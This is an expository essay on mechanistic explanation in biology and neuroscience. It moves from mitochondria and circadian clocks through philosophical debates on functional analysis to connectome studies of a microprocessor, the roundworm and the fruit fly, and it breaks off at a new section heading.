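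Knowledge of the Golgi apparatus's operations later changed how researchers identified and divided it. At first, researchers trying to extract it from cells could identify it only by its appearance, and couldn't measure how pure their samples were. Then they found that an enzyme attaching the sugar galactose to proteins was concentrated in Golgi fractions and apparently missing from other membranes. Tracking this enzyme showed that the usual methods recovered only 30 to 40 per cent of it. Marilyn Farquhar and Palade describe this work in Gall and colleagues' collection, along with experiments on the stack of flattened sacs that makes up most of the organelle. In liver cells, osmium stained sacs on the side where proteins enter, while two enzymes that remove phosphate appeared only on the side where proteins leave. So sacs that looked alike were chemically different, though in 1981 Farquhar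 and Palade still didn't know what most of the differences were for.

### The missing intermediate

By the mid-1950s biochemists knew that mitochondria made most of a cell's ATP, but they still couldn't explain how. In glycolysis, an enzyme attaches phosphate to a fragment of sugar, and another enzyme transfers it to ADP. They expected something similar in oxidative phosphorylation. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that when hydrogen passes from one carrier, A, to the next, B, an unknown substance C forms an energy-rich bond with A, written A~C:

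AH₂ + B + C → A~C + BH₂

A~C + ADP + phosphate → A + C + ATP

Biochemists spent about two decades looking for such an intermediate and never found it.

In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that they were looking for the wrong thing. In his account, electron transport pumps protons, which are hydrogen ions, out of the matrix across the inner membrane. This leaves the matrix negatively charged and less acidic than the other side, so protons tend to flow back. They return through the enzyme that makes ATP, and their flow drives the reaction. The force on the protons, expressed in volts, is roughly

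Δp = Δψ + 0.06 × ΔpH

where Δψ is the voltage across the membrane and ΔpH is the difference in acidity on the pH scale. With typical values of 0.17 volts and half a pH unit, the force is 0.2 volts. A mole of protons flowing back then releases about 19 kilojoules. Making a mole of ATP in a cell takes about 50, so each molecule of ATP requires at least three protons.

If Slater was right, the membrane only had to hold the enzymes, and a leak would do no harm. For Mitchell it had to be a closed barrier, because protons that leaked back through it would make no ATP. Much of the evidence fitted both views. The poison dinitrophenol, for instance, stops mitochondria from making ATP but lets them go on consuming oxygen. Supporters of the chemical theory could explain this by saying that it destroyed the intermediate, and Mitchell by saying that it carried protons back across the membrane.

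In 1974 Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built a system for which the two theories gave different predictions. They made small closed sacs from soybean fats and added a bacterial protein that pumps protons when light shines on it, along with the ATP-making enzyme from cow-heart mitochondria. In the light, the sacs made ATP, even though they contained no electron transport chain that could have produced Slater's intermediate. The experiment showed that a proton gradient is enough to drive the enzyme, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it played a major role in resolving the dispute.

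Mitchell's hypothesis changed both decompositions. In the functional one, pumping protons out and letting them return replaced the formation of an intermediate. In the structural one, the membrane became a working part, because it separates the two populations of protons whose difference stores the energy. A biochemist who had studied only dissolved enzymes could not have discovered this operation, because it stops when the membrane is ground up.

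### Recomposition and the circadian clock

Racker and Stoeckenius carried out a *recomposition*, in which they put parts back together and showed that the parts produced the phenomenon. For many mechanisms, nobody can yet do this in a test tube, so researchers have to use a simulation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain that a diagram is often not enough because it shows how the parts are connected but leaves readers to imagine them working. People solve pulley problems one pulley at a time, even though all the pulleys move together, and they lose track when many parts act on one another.

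*Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* applies the point to the clock that gives animals their daily rhythms. In mammals, many individual nerve cells in a small brain region called the suprachiasmatic nucleus keep time. They make two proteins, PER and CRY, from the genes *Per* and *Cry*. The proteins join together, enter the cell's nucleus and inhibit the genes, so the cell makes less of both. With this feedback, the amounts could repeatedly rise and fall, or they could settle at a constant level, as the temperature does in a room with a good thermostat.

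A simplified model, based on one that Brian Goodwin introduced in the 1960s, shows what decides between the two. Let x₁ be the amount of messenger RNA copied from a gene, x₂ the amount of protein outside the nucleus, and x₃ the amount inside it:

dx₁/dt = k/(1 + x₃ʰ) − x₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃

The constant k sets the maximum rate of production, and h sets how sharply the protein shuts production down. When protein is plentiful, doubling the amount of protein divides production by about 2ʰ.

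There is always one set of amounts at which nothing changes. To see whether the system stays there, we can disturb it slightly. If g measures how strongly production responds to a small change in x₃ near that point, the disturbance dies away when g is below 8 and grows into a lasting rhythm when g is above 8. At the balance point, g equals h × x₃ʰ/(1 + x₃ʰ), which is always less than h. So the loop can keep time only if h is greater than 8, meaning that doubling an already large amount of protein would have to cut production more than 256-fold. With more steps, such as further changes to the protein before it acts, the requirement is much weaker:

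| Steps in the loop | Value h must exceed for a lasting rhythm |
|---|---|
| 2 | No value is high enough |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.4 |

All four loops can be described as a protein inhibiting its own production. Whether a loop produces a rhythm depends on the number of steps and on h, so a biologist who left out entry into the nucleus might wrongly conclude that the mechanism could not work. The numbers don't apply to real cells, because the model assumes that every step runs at the same speed.

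Even an accurate simulation of one cell would leave much of the phenomenon unexplained. The nerve cells also have to synchronize with one another, adjust to local time in response to light, and pass the rhythm on to other organs. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* argues that nobody would discover these operations by studying genes and proteins inside a single cell. And a successful simulation shows only that a proposed mechanism could produce the rhythm. As Bechtel and Abrahamsen acknowledge, different mechanisms can lead to the same predictions, so researchers still need evidence that the cell contains the one they have modelled.

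### Did these cases succeed because they were easy?

Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate their view of explanation with research on respiration and the Golgi apparatus, which is famous because it succeeded. These cases therefore don't show how often attempts to combine the two decompositions succeed. To find out, one would need to list the parts and operations that researchers were proposing at some date, say 1940, and trace what became of them all.

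In 1953 Chapman and Hillier saw infoldings of the plasma membrane, which directly surrounds the cell's contents, in electron micrographs of bacteria. Biologists named them mesosomes and linked them to various operations, but in the 1970s they concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. So proposing an operation for a structure does not show that the structure is real. The evidence for the Golgi apparatus was better because Palade's group had followed proteins through it. Philosophers disagree about why biologists gave up on mesosomes. Sylvia Culp thinks it was because independent techniques failed to confirm them, while Nicolas Rasmussen replies that such general principles are too vague to explain what the biologists decided.

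Cells may also be unusually easy to divide into parts. Many of their organelles are surrounded by membranes and stay intact in a centrifuge. Fractionation is much less informative about operations that depend on loose or brief associations, because breaking the cell open can disrupt those associations and leave the enzymes in the remaining liquid. Silberstein and Chemero's counterexamples come from systems neuroscience, and success with mitochondria gives little reason to expect that the approach will work there.

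When attempts to match a part with an operation keep failing, either the decomposition is wrong or nobody has yet found a way to observe the two together, and the failures alone don't show which. The Golgi apparatus and the mitochondrion would both have looked like failures in 1940, when cytologists had known of them for more than forty years but nobody had shown what either one did. The obstacle was a lack of suitable techniques, and within about twenty-five years researchers had linked both to operations.

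## Can operations be explained without knowing the parts?

Hans Krebs published his cycle of reactions in 1937, more than ten years before anyone showed that it runs in mitochondria. Philosophers disagree about whether an account like his is already an explanation or only half of one. Psychologists are usually in the same position as Krebs. They can often work out the steps by which people recognise or remember something, but they rarely know which nerve cells perform them.

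The standard account of how a list of operations can explain something comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). He describes two ways to explain dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a particular way under certain conditions. One is to bring the behaviour under a general law. For example, an object less dense than water rises when released under water because the upward force of the water exceeds its weight. The other is to analyse the disposition, or capacity, into simpler capacities whose "programmed" exercise amounts to the original one. By "programmed" Cummins means organised in a way that could be written as a program or flow chart. An assembly line can make a car because each worker or machine can do one task, and a car results when they do their tasks in the right order.

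The simpler capacities don't have to belong to parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the whole person does the stirring and pouring. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes a psychological example from Cummins's later work. If you stare at a bright shape and then look at a wall, you see an afterimage, which seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. Cummins explains this by saying that people can register the size of an image on the retina and the distance to a surface, and compute an apparent size from the two. Apparent size is roughly the angle the image covers multiplied by the distance. The afterimage always covers the same angle, so a shape that looks 20 centimetres wide on a wall four metres away looks 10 centimetres wide at two metres. Cummins lists these three operations without saying which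 parts of the eye or brain perform them.

Cummins admits that some analyses of this kind are trivial. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of the circulation, but knowing this teaches us little. An analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in type, because more of the explanation then depends on how they are organised. The best cases come from computer science, where capacities such as storing ones and zeros can be organised to solve logic problems. Cummins also notes that the more the organisation explains, the less the physical details matter. A person and a machine might solve a problem in the same way, and the same explanation would then cover both, whereas a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds share no such explanation.

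### Searching a remembered list

In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers to remember. After a delay he showed them a test number, and they pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, lists the operations that Sternberg attributed to the participants: taking in the symbols, representing the numbers, checking whether the test number was on the list, reaching a verdict and responding. Psychologists often draw a model like this as a row of boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for an operation, and the drawing doesn't specify where in the brain that operation happens.

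Sternberg used response times to find out how people do the checking. Suppose they compare the test number with one entry at a time and stop when they find a match. With a list of six, they would make 3.5 comparisons on average if the number is there and six if it isn't, so they should be quicker to say yes than to say no. Sternberg found that both answers took equally long. He concluded that people go through the whole list before answering, even if they have already found a match.

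His result also fits a procedure in which people compare the test number with all the entries at once. If they have a fixed capacity for making comparisons and divide it among six, each comparison takes six times as long, and they answer when all six have finished. Let c be the time one comparison takes at full capacity. For a list of six, the procedures then predict these average times for the checking:

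| Procedure | Number on the list | Number not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, stopping at a match | 3.5c | 6c |
| One at a time, to the end of the list | 6c | 6c |
| All at once, with shared capacity | 6c | 6c |

Equal response times therefore count against stopping at a match, but they don't show whether people make the comparisons in turn or together.

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be explained. The computational level concerns which function the system computes and why that function suits the task. All three procedures compute the same function, which gives "yes" if the number is on the list and "no" otherwise. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and the steps it takes to reach the output, and here the procedures differ. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out those steps.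 A functional decomposition belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, and the dispute is about how far it can explain the system without an account of the implementation.

### Different parts, same operations

The best-known argument that operations can be explained without knowing the parts comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out in 1974 that the same kind of event can happen in physically different ways. Philosophers call this *multiple realization*. For example, people can pay with coins, with banknotes or by signing a cheque. A generalisation about payments can be true of all of these, although they have nothing interesting in common physically, so an economist who replaced it with statements about metal and paper would lose what they share. Similarly, a person, a laptop and a clerk with a card index could all search a list to the end before answering whether an item is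 on it, and all three would take as long to answer "yes" as "no".

Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that generalisations of this kind may not carry over from one case to the next. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which are similarly tough and green. Since they have different causal powers, Kim argued, finding a pattern in jadeite gives us no good reason to expect it in nephrite. The laptop and the person also behave differently when the list is long enough, because a laptop can search a million numbers and a person can't keep that many in mind. Fodor's argument shows that one explanation can cover many different systems as long as they behave alike, but we have to study people to know which procedure Sternberg's participants used.

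Philosophers who defend the autonomy of psychology often fail to distinguish three claims: that researchers can discover operations before they know the parts, that they can confirm an account of the operations without evidence about the parts, and that such an account can be a complete explanation without mentioning the parts. Hardly anyone denies that operations can be discovered first, as the Krebs cycle was. Weiskopf adds that psychologists often have to start with the operations, because the only physical system they could take apart is the nervous system, and its anatomy gives few clues to how people think. They usually analyse the capacity first and then look for structures that fit. The arguments that follow are about confirmation and completeness.

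### Functional analyses as sketches

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, deny that an account of operations is a separate kind of explanation. They call it a sketch of a mechanism, with some of the structure missing. It becomes a full mechanistic explanation when researchers fill in that structure. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing the paper, Piccinini concluded that psychologists and neuroscientists describe different aspects of the same mechanisms.

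As Rumana reconstructs it, their argument starts from the fact that operations and the things that perform them depend on each other. A comparison, for example, needs something to make it. The operations we propose therefore limit what the parts could be. If people search a list to the end, their heads must contain parts that hold the list, make the comparisons, and keep a record of a match until the search is over. The parts also limit the operations. A nerve cell needs about a millisecond to fire, so a chain of cells firing one after another can have at most a few hundred links in half a second. This rules out any procedure that needs a million consecutive steps in that time, however well it predicts people's answers.

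Critics accept that operations and parts depend on each other, but they don't think this makes a description of the operations alone incomplete. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* makes a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver argue from what functional analyses should be to what they are. Even if psychologists ought to add the neural details, the models they have published might not be sketches of anything neural.

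Craver's underlying worry is that, without parts, we can't tell a real explanation from a story that fits the data. He wrote in 2007 that if the boxes in a diagram don't correspond to components, the diagram either redescribes the phenomenon or shows one way it could come about. In 2011 he and David Kaplan turned this into a requirement for explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience. The variables in a successful model must correspond to components of the mechanism or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. This excludes models that only relate inputs to outputs. For example, a straight line that gives the response time for each length of list may predict Sternberg's data very well without describing anything that happens between seeing the number and pulling the lever.

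Many philosophers took Kaplan and Craver to mean that a model must include every detail, or that more detail always makes a better explanation. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they required only some detail about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Craver co-wrote, says that the critics were attacking a caricature. That is a little unfair to the critics, since Kaplan had written in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Sternberg's model could meet the clarified requirement even though nobody knows which cells make the comparisons, as long as something in the brain does make them that way.

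Weiskopf answers Craver's worry by separating how much evidence there is for a model from how much detail it contains. Evidence, including behavioural evidence, can turn a possible account into a well-supported one without adding anything to the model. For example, if we analyse a child's ability to divide as a combination of copying numbers, multiplying and adding, we can test whether the child can do each of these separately. This is a good answer to the charge that an analysis without parts must remain a guess. But behavioural evidence sometimes fails to decide between analyses. The response times for Sternberg's lists fit two procedures, and further behavioural experiments may or may not tell them apart.

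### Psychological models and brain scans

Weiskopf bases his argument on three models of how people recognise and classify objects. The first is JIM, by John Hummel and Irving Biederman. Its seven layers start from the edges in a line drawing and build a description of the object in terms of "geons", simple solid shapes such as bricks, cones and cylinders. The description stays much the same when the object turns, so JIM can recognise it from different angles.

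ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are models of how people categorize things. Each compares a new item with what it has in memory, giving more weight to the properties that matter for the task. ALCOVE stores every example separately, while SUSTAIN stores clusters that each usually summarize several similar examples. In SUSTAIN, the cluster that best matches the new item suppresses the others and determines the answer.

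These models do have components, unlike Cummins's analysis of the afterimage. But in a later paper, *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, Weiskopf says that such models characterise their components mainly by what they do, with no essential mention of what they consist of or where they are. He thinks the models describe part of the causal structure of the mind without describing a mechanism. One component may correspond to activity spread over much of the brain, and he argues that if we count that activity as a part, it becomes unclear what the word "mechanism" excludes.

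JIM also relies on "fast enabling links", which carry signals at infinite speed and so cannot exist in a brain. The links make the units for features of the same geon fire in step. Given a cone on top of a brick, the model uses this timing to separate the cone's features from the brick's, and it doesn't work without the links. Weiskopf concludes that a model can explain a system even though some of the model's essential elements correspond to nothing in that system.

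Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that all three models are mechanism sketches. He agrees that the links are a fiction, but says they explain nothing. They stand in for whatever keeps features together in a real brain, and they raise the question, for neuroscientists, of whether nerve cells can fire in step without making one another more or less active. Povich seems right about this. JIM shows what a recogniser could do if it had a way of keeping features together, but it does not show how people do this.

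Povich also argues that brain imaging can locate components even when they are widely spread. In one test of JIM, Kenneth Hayworth and Biederman showed people pairs of incomplete line drawings in a scanner. Some drawings lacked every other line and corner of each part of the object, and others lacked half of the parts. The second drawing in a pair could contain exactly what the first had left out. The researchers assumed that a brain region responds less when it processes the same thing twice. In a region involved in recognising objects, the response fell when the two drawings showed the same parts through different lines, but not when they showed different parts of the same object. This suggests that the region represents parts of objects rather than particular lines or whole objects. The result fits JIM, but it would also fit other models that divide objects into parts, and it doesn't test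 most of JIM's seven layers.

His main evidence is a model-based fMRI study of ALCOVE and SUSTAIN by Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston. In model-based fMRI, researchers calculate the value that a model's internal variable should have on each trial, allow for the delay in the blood flow that the scanner measures, and look for brain regions whose signal rises and falls in the same way. Participants learned which of two holes each of eight cartoon beetles lived in. A simple rule, such as thick legs for one hole and thin legs for the other, worked for six beetles, and the other two were exceptions. SUSTAIN predicts that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly than the other beetles, while ALCOVE predicts no difference because it stores every beetle separately, whether or not it is an exception. Both models predict that people make larger errors on the exceptions and that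 the errors shrink with practice.

Both of SUSTAIN's variables, recognition strength and error, matched activity in the hippocampus and neighbouring parts of the medial temporal lobe, while only the error variable from ALCOVE did. Povich concludes that SUSTAIN is better supported as a description of the mechanism, and that the researchers treated the two models as sketches, since they set out to map SUSTAIN onto the brain.

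The study shows that evidence about the brain can bear on a psychological model, but it is weaker evidence for a mapping between the two. The matching activity covered several structures on both sides of the brain, and a correlation with recognition strength doesn't show that anything in them corresponds to a cluster. It also isn't clear that only a brain scan could answer the question. Povich says behaviour confirms the models equally well, but a psychologist could show people old and new beetles, ask which they had seen before, and test whether they recognise exceptions more strongly.

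### Can an account of operations be complete?

Povich accepts that behavioural evidence can support and refine psychologists' models, but he thinks the models explain only if their parts correspond to brain regions that carry out the relevant computations. Lawrence Shapiro defended the opposite view in 2017, and Rumana reports that he used Sternberg's experiment to argue for it. People in that experiment took as long to answer when the number was on the list as when it wasn't. If Sternberg was right, this is because they checked every entry before answering, and Shapiro sees no need to add what does the checking. Similarly, even if a brain scan helped us choose SUSTAIN over ALCOVE, we could still explain why people remember the exceptional beetles by saying that they store them in separate clusters, without mentioning the hippocampus.

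Rumana proposes a compromise that depends on the question being asked. If we ask why Socrates died rather than lived, it is enough to say that his drink contained poison. If we ask for a full explanation of his death, everything that made a difference to how it happened is relevant. Shapiro asks the first sort of question, since he wants to know why the response times were equal rather than different, and Rumana concedes that an account of operations can answer it completely. Rumana concedes the same for explanations of general types of behaviour, where the operations may be stable while the parts vary. Piccinini and Craver's view then applies only to full explanations of single episodes, such as one participant pulling one lever on one occasion. This is a large concession, since psychologists seldom try to explain everything about a single response.

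Rumana thinks that even for single episodes, a description of the brain may leave something out. Sternberg's participants mostly pulled the correct lever, and the instructions and the list determined which lever was correct. If correctness depends on the task in a way that we can't reduce to what the participant's brain does or evolved to do, no amount of neural detail will turn a functional analysis into a purely mechanistic explanation. Rumana leaves open whether correctness depends on the task in this way.

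Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out structure can improve an explanation. Some patterns of organisation recur in systems made of very different materials, and describing the materials can hide what the systems have in common. In one such pattern, common in the gene circuits of bacteria, X switches on Y, and Z comes on only when X is on and there is enough Y. Suppose the amount of Y is 1 − e⁻ᵗ at time t after X comes on, and Z comes on when that amount reaches 0.5. This takes about 0.69 units of time, so a signal from X that is shorter than that has no effect on Z, while a longer one switches it on. We can see why the circuit filters out brief signals without knowing which genes are involved, and predict that any other system with the same connections and a similar delay will do so too. Adding the chemistry of a particular gene would make the explanation longer and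 limit it to fewer cases.

This is a good reason to leave out what the components are made of, but it doesn't show that we can do without components. The explanation still relies on there being three components connected in a particular way, and it would be false of a bacterium that filtered signals in some other way. So it is compatible with the requirement that a model include some detail about the mechanism. Cummins's analysis of the afterimage is a better test case because it assigns nothing to any component.

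Whether an account of operations is complete therefore depends on the question. SUSTAIN may be all we need to explain why people remember exceptions well. But as Povich points out, someone may also want to know how hippocampal damage would affect a person's ability to classify things, and researchers can't use SUSTAIN to answer that until they have mapped it onto the brain. The mapping can also fail if the operations in a psychological model don't match the way functions are divided among brain regions. Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* leaves open how far psychological and neural models can diverge, and how to reconcile them when they disagree.

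## Does a complete map of the parts reveal what they do?

Sternberg had a list of operations and no parts to assign them to. Some neuroscientists now have the opposite problem, with a nearly complete map of a nervous system's cells and connections, called a *connectome*, but no account of what the cells do. If they can't work this out from the map, it may leave out something that matters, or it may contain everything and still be hard to interpret. To tell which, it helps to start with a system that we have complete information about and whose operations we already know.

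### A microprocessor running three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. The chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had removed its casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one controls whether current flows between the other two. Because all the transistors follow this rule, the wiring diagram was enough to build a simulation that runs real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could read or change any transistor at any moment, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain.

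Engineers already had a functional decomposition of this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits needed to carry it out. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers, and the next might write the result to memory. Engineers also knew which area of the chip performs each operation, and how transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up part of the arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this they could recover with standard neuroscience methods.

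In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

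The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and none is specialised for one game. But a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that each of the 186 transistors was specialised for one game, some of them for Donkey Kong.

A general-purpose part can look specialised when damage to it affects only some tasks. Suppose a damaged transistor makes an adder lose the carry from its lowest column. In binary, 5 + 2 is 101 + 010, which needs no carry, so the adder still gives 7. But 5 + 1 is 101 + 001, and without the carry the adder gives 4 instead of 6. A game that has to add 5 and 1 before its first frame may crash, while a game that only adds 5 and 2 will run normally. The transistor's function is to help carry a digit, whichever game is running.

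Forcing a transistor to stay on is also different from removing it. A transistor stuck on can send wrong signals to whatever it connects to, so some of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game may have done so by interfering with other circuits.

### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording also tried methods that leave the chip undamaged. They counted a transistor as "spiking", like a neuron, whenever it switched from off to on.

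| Method | What they found | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections, in the area with three of the registers | Groups that mostly stored a value, inverted a signal, or controlled the registers' access to a shared line | These roles are real, but they don't explain how the processor computes |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five examples they present have no direct role in setting brightness |
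| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Any two were almost unrelated, but the whole group was not | The pattern resembles brain recordings but doesn't identify any operation |
| Averaging activity over an area of the chip | Each area had its own rhythms, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Links from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The first two links exist, but so does the one that was missing in Pitfall |
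| Summarising the activity of all transistors as six patterns over time | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

(The accumulator is a register that holds the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero.)

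So the methods did produce some true findings, but Jonas and Kording could pick these out because they already knew the design. For example, they interpreted the six patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose engineers had documented. Without those signals, they would have had six unlabelled curves. They had also chosen the number six by hand, because it made the results easiest to interpret. Similarly, the grouping by connections puts inverters together, but only someone who knows what an inverter is can recognise them.

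The simulation is a successful recomposition, since the parts, connected as they are in the chip, produce the games. Nobody had to identify any operations to build it. When Racker and Stoeckenius made ATP in artificial sacs, they chose the ingredients to test a particular account of what each one did. Copying every part and connection doesn't test an account of this kind, so it can succeed without explaining how the system works.

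### Would better experiments have worked?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. Neurons vary continuously, act partly at random, and have far more inputs than transistors. They are also slower, and many more of them are active in parallel. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip over a few years. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still work on a brain. Jonas and Kording reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of component, far fewer modules and no randomness. This reply is persuasive for the tuning curves, since the activity of a transistor or a neuron can vary with brightness without controlling it. It is less persuasive for the lesions, because many single transistors are vital to the chip but few single neurons are vital to a large brain. Damage to brain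 tissue may therefore have milder and more specific effects.

Another objection is that the games were a poor choice of task. Each game uses many of the chip's operations at once, and the simulated chip was only starting the game, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one operation of the brain.

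They also concede that better theories would have helped. Knowing that processors contain adders, for example, would have let them look for one. They had a full structural decomposition but deliberately did without a functional one. In the successful cases in cell biology, researchers did not do without one. Biochemists knew that something had to make ATP before anyone found the knobs on the mitochondrial membrane. The study is therefore good evidence that a complete map and unlimited recordings do not by themselves yield the operations, but much weaker evidence that neuroscientists who start from good hypotheses will fail.

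### The worm's wiring and its signals

Most wiring diagrams of nervous systems contain less information than the chip's. Neurons don't all follow one known rule, and a picture of a synapse, the contact through which one neuron affects another, doesn't always show whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has been the main test case because it has only 302 neurons, researchers can identify each one, and the connections are much the same in every worm. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* suggested that a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

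In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the worm's wiring with the signals that pass through it. They bred worms in which a pulse of light could activate a chosen neuron, while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded activity in the rest of the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs there. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

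The wiring did predict some of this. Directly connected neurons were more likely to pass the test than neurons linked only through others, and the chance fell as the route between them got longer. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network instead of relying only on direct connections. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, estimated its sign from gene activity, and used the simulation to predict the response of every pair of neurons. The simulation scored below 0 on their measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting the average response for every pair.

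Wrong signs could explain part of the failure. For instance, a neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it with another. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted every sign and strength in the simulation to fit their measurements, without adding any connections that were absent from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

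Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. To test whether this mattered, Randi and colleagues studied mutant worms in which much of this release is defective. In the mutants, a smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and the signals agreed somewhat better with the anatomy. Activating a neuron called RID in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron it isn't directly connected to. These responses were weak or absent in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through these chemicals, which even a perfect wiring diagram would not show.

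The mismatch may have other causes. The simulation assumed particular time delays and response curves, some of which may have been wrong. The worms were immobilised for recording, and the genetic changes had made them much less active than ordinary worms. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign, so a single number for each pair is a simplification. Still, when Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together in immobilised but unstimulated worms, they did better using their measured signals than using the wiring.

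Even a map of signals doesn't show what operations the parts perform. For example, activating the neuron AVJ excites AVD. Randi and colleagues infer that AVJ helps to coordinate backward movement, but only because earlier experiments had linked AVD to moving backwards. Maps of wiring and maps of signals can also suggest different groupings. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* sorted neurons by how they synchronised in a simulation based on wiring, and the groups differed from the six that another analysis had found in the measured signals. The comparison is imperfect, since the two data sets don't cover the same neurons, but it suggests that how we divide a system into subsystems may depend on which map we start from.

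### Predicting how a fly feeds

The results for the fruit fly are much more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons in the fly's central brain, linked by about 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage v that changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V))/T

where V is the resting voltage, g is the combined effect of recent input, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, v drifts back to V. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if it is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, and the change then fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage has risen 7 millivolts above rest. With these values, a resting neuron fires if signals arrive at about 160 of its excitatory synapses at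 once.

Shiu and colleagues chose 0.275 for the model's only free parameter and took the other constants from earlier work. They used an algorithm's predictions of the chemical each neuron releases to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit.

In simulations with the fly's real wiring, activating the neurons that taste sugar always sent a signal to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis so that the fly can feed. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, the signal reached MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

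Then they tested the model on living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron one by one with light and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four lifted the proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 types, so it is more informative that the model picked out 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm. Over all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

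Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt. In a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, although from the synapse counts alone we would expect both groups to. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the effect of the other group, though nobody has yet tested this in flies.

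The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom has no effect on feeding, probably because simulated neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting them changes nothing. Phantom seems to inhibit a second inhibitory neuron, which would reduce that neuron's inhibition of the feeding circuit. Another cell type, Usnea, affects feeding strongly in real flies but not in the model. It appears to depend on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out and that also carry some of the signals that don't appear in the worm's wiring diagram.

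Shiu and colleagues also relied heavily on earlier research on behaviour. They knew which neurons detect sugar and which motor neuron moves the proboscis, so they could ask which neurons connected them. If they had only had the wiring, with no labels on the inputs and outputs, they could have run the same simulation without learning that it involved feeding.

### Adding the task

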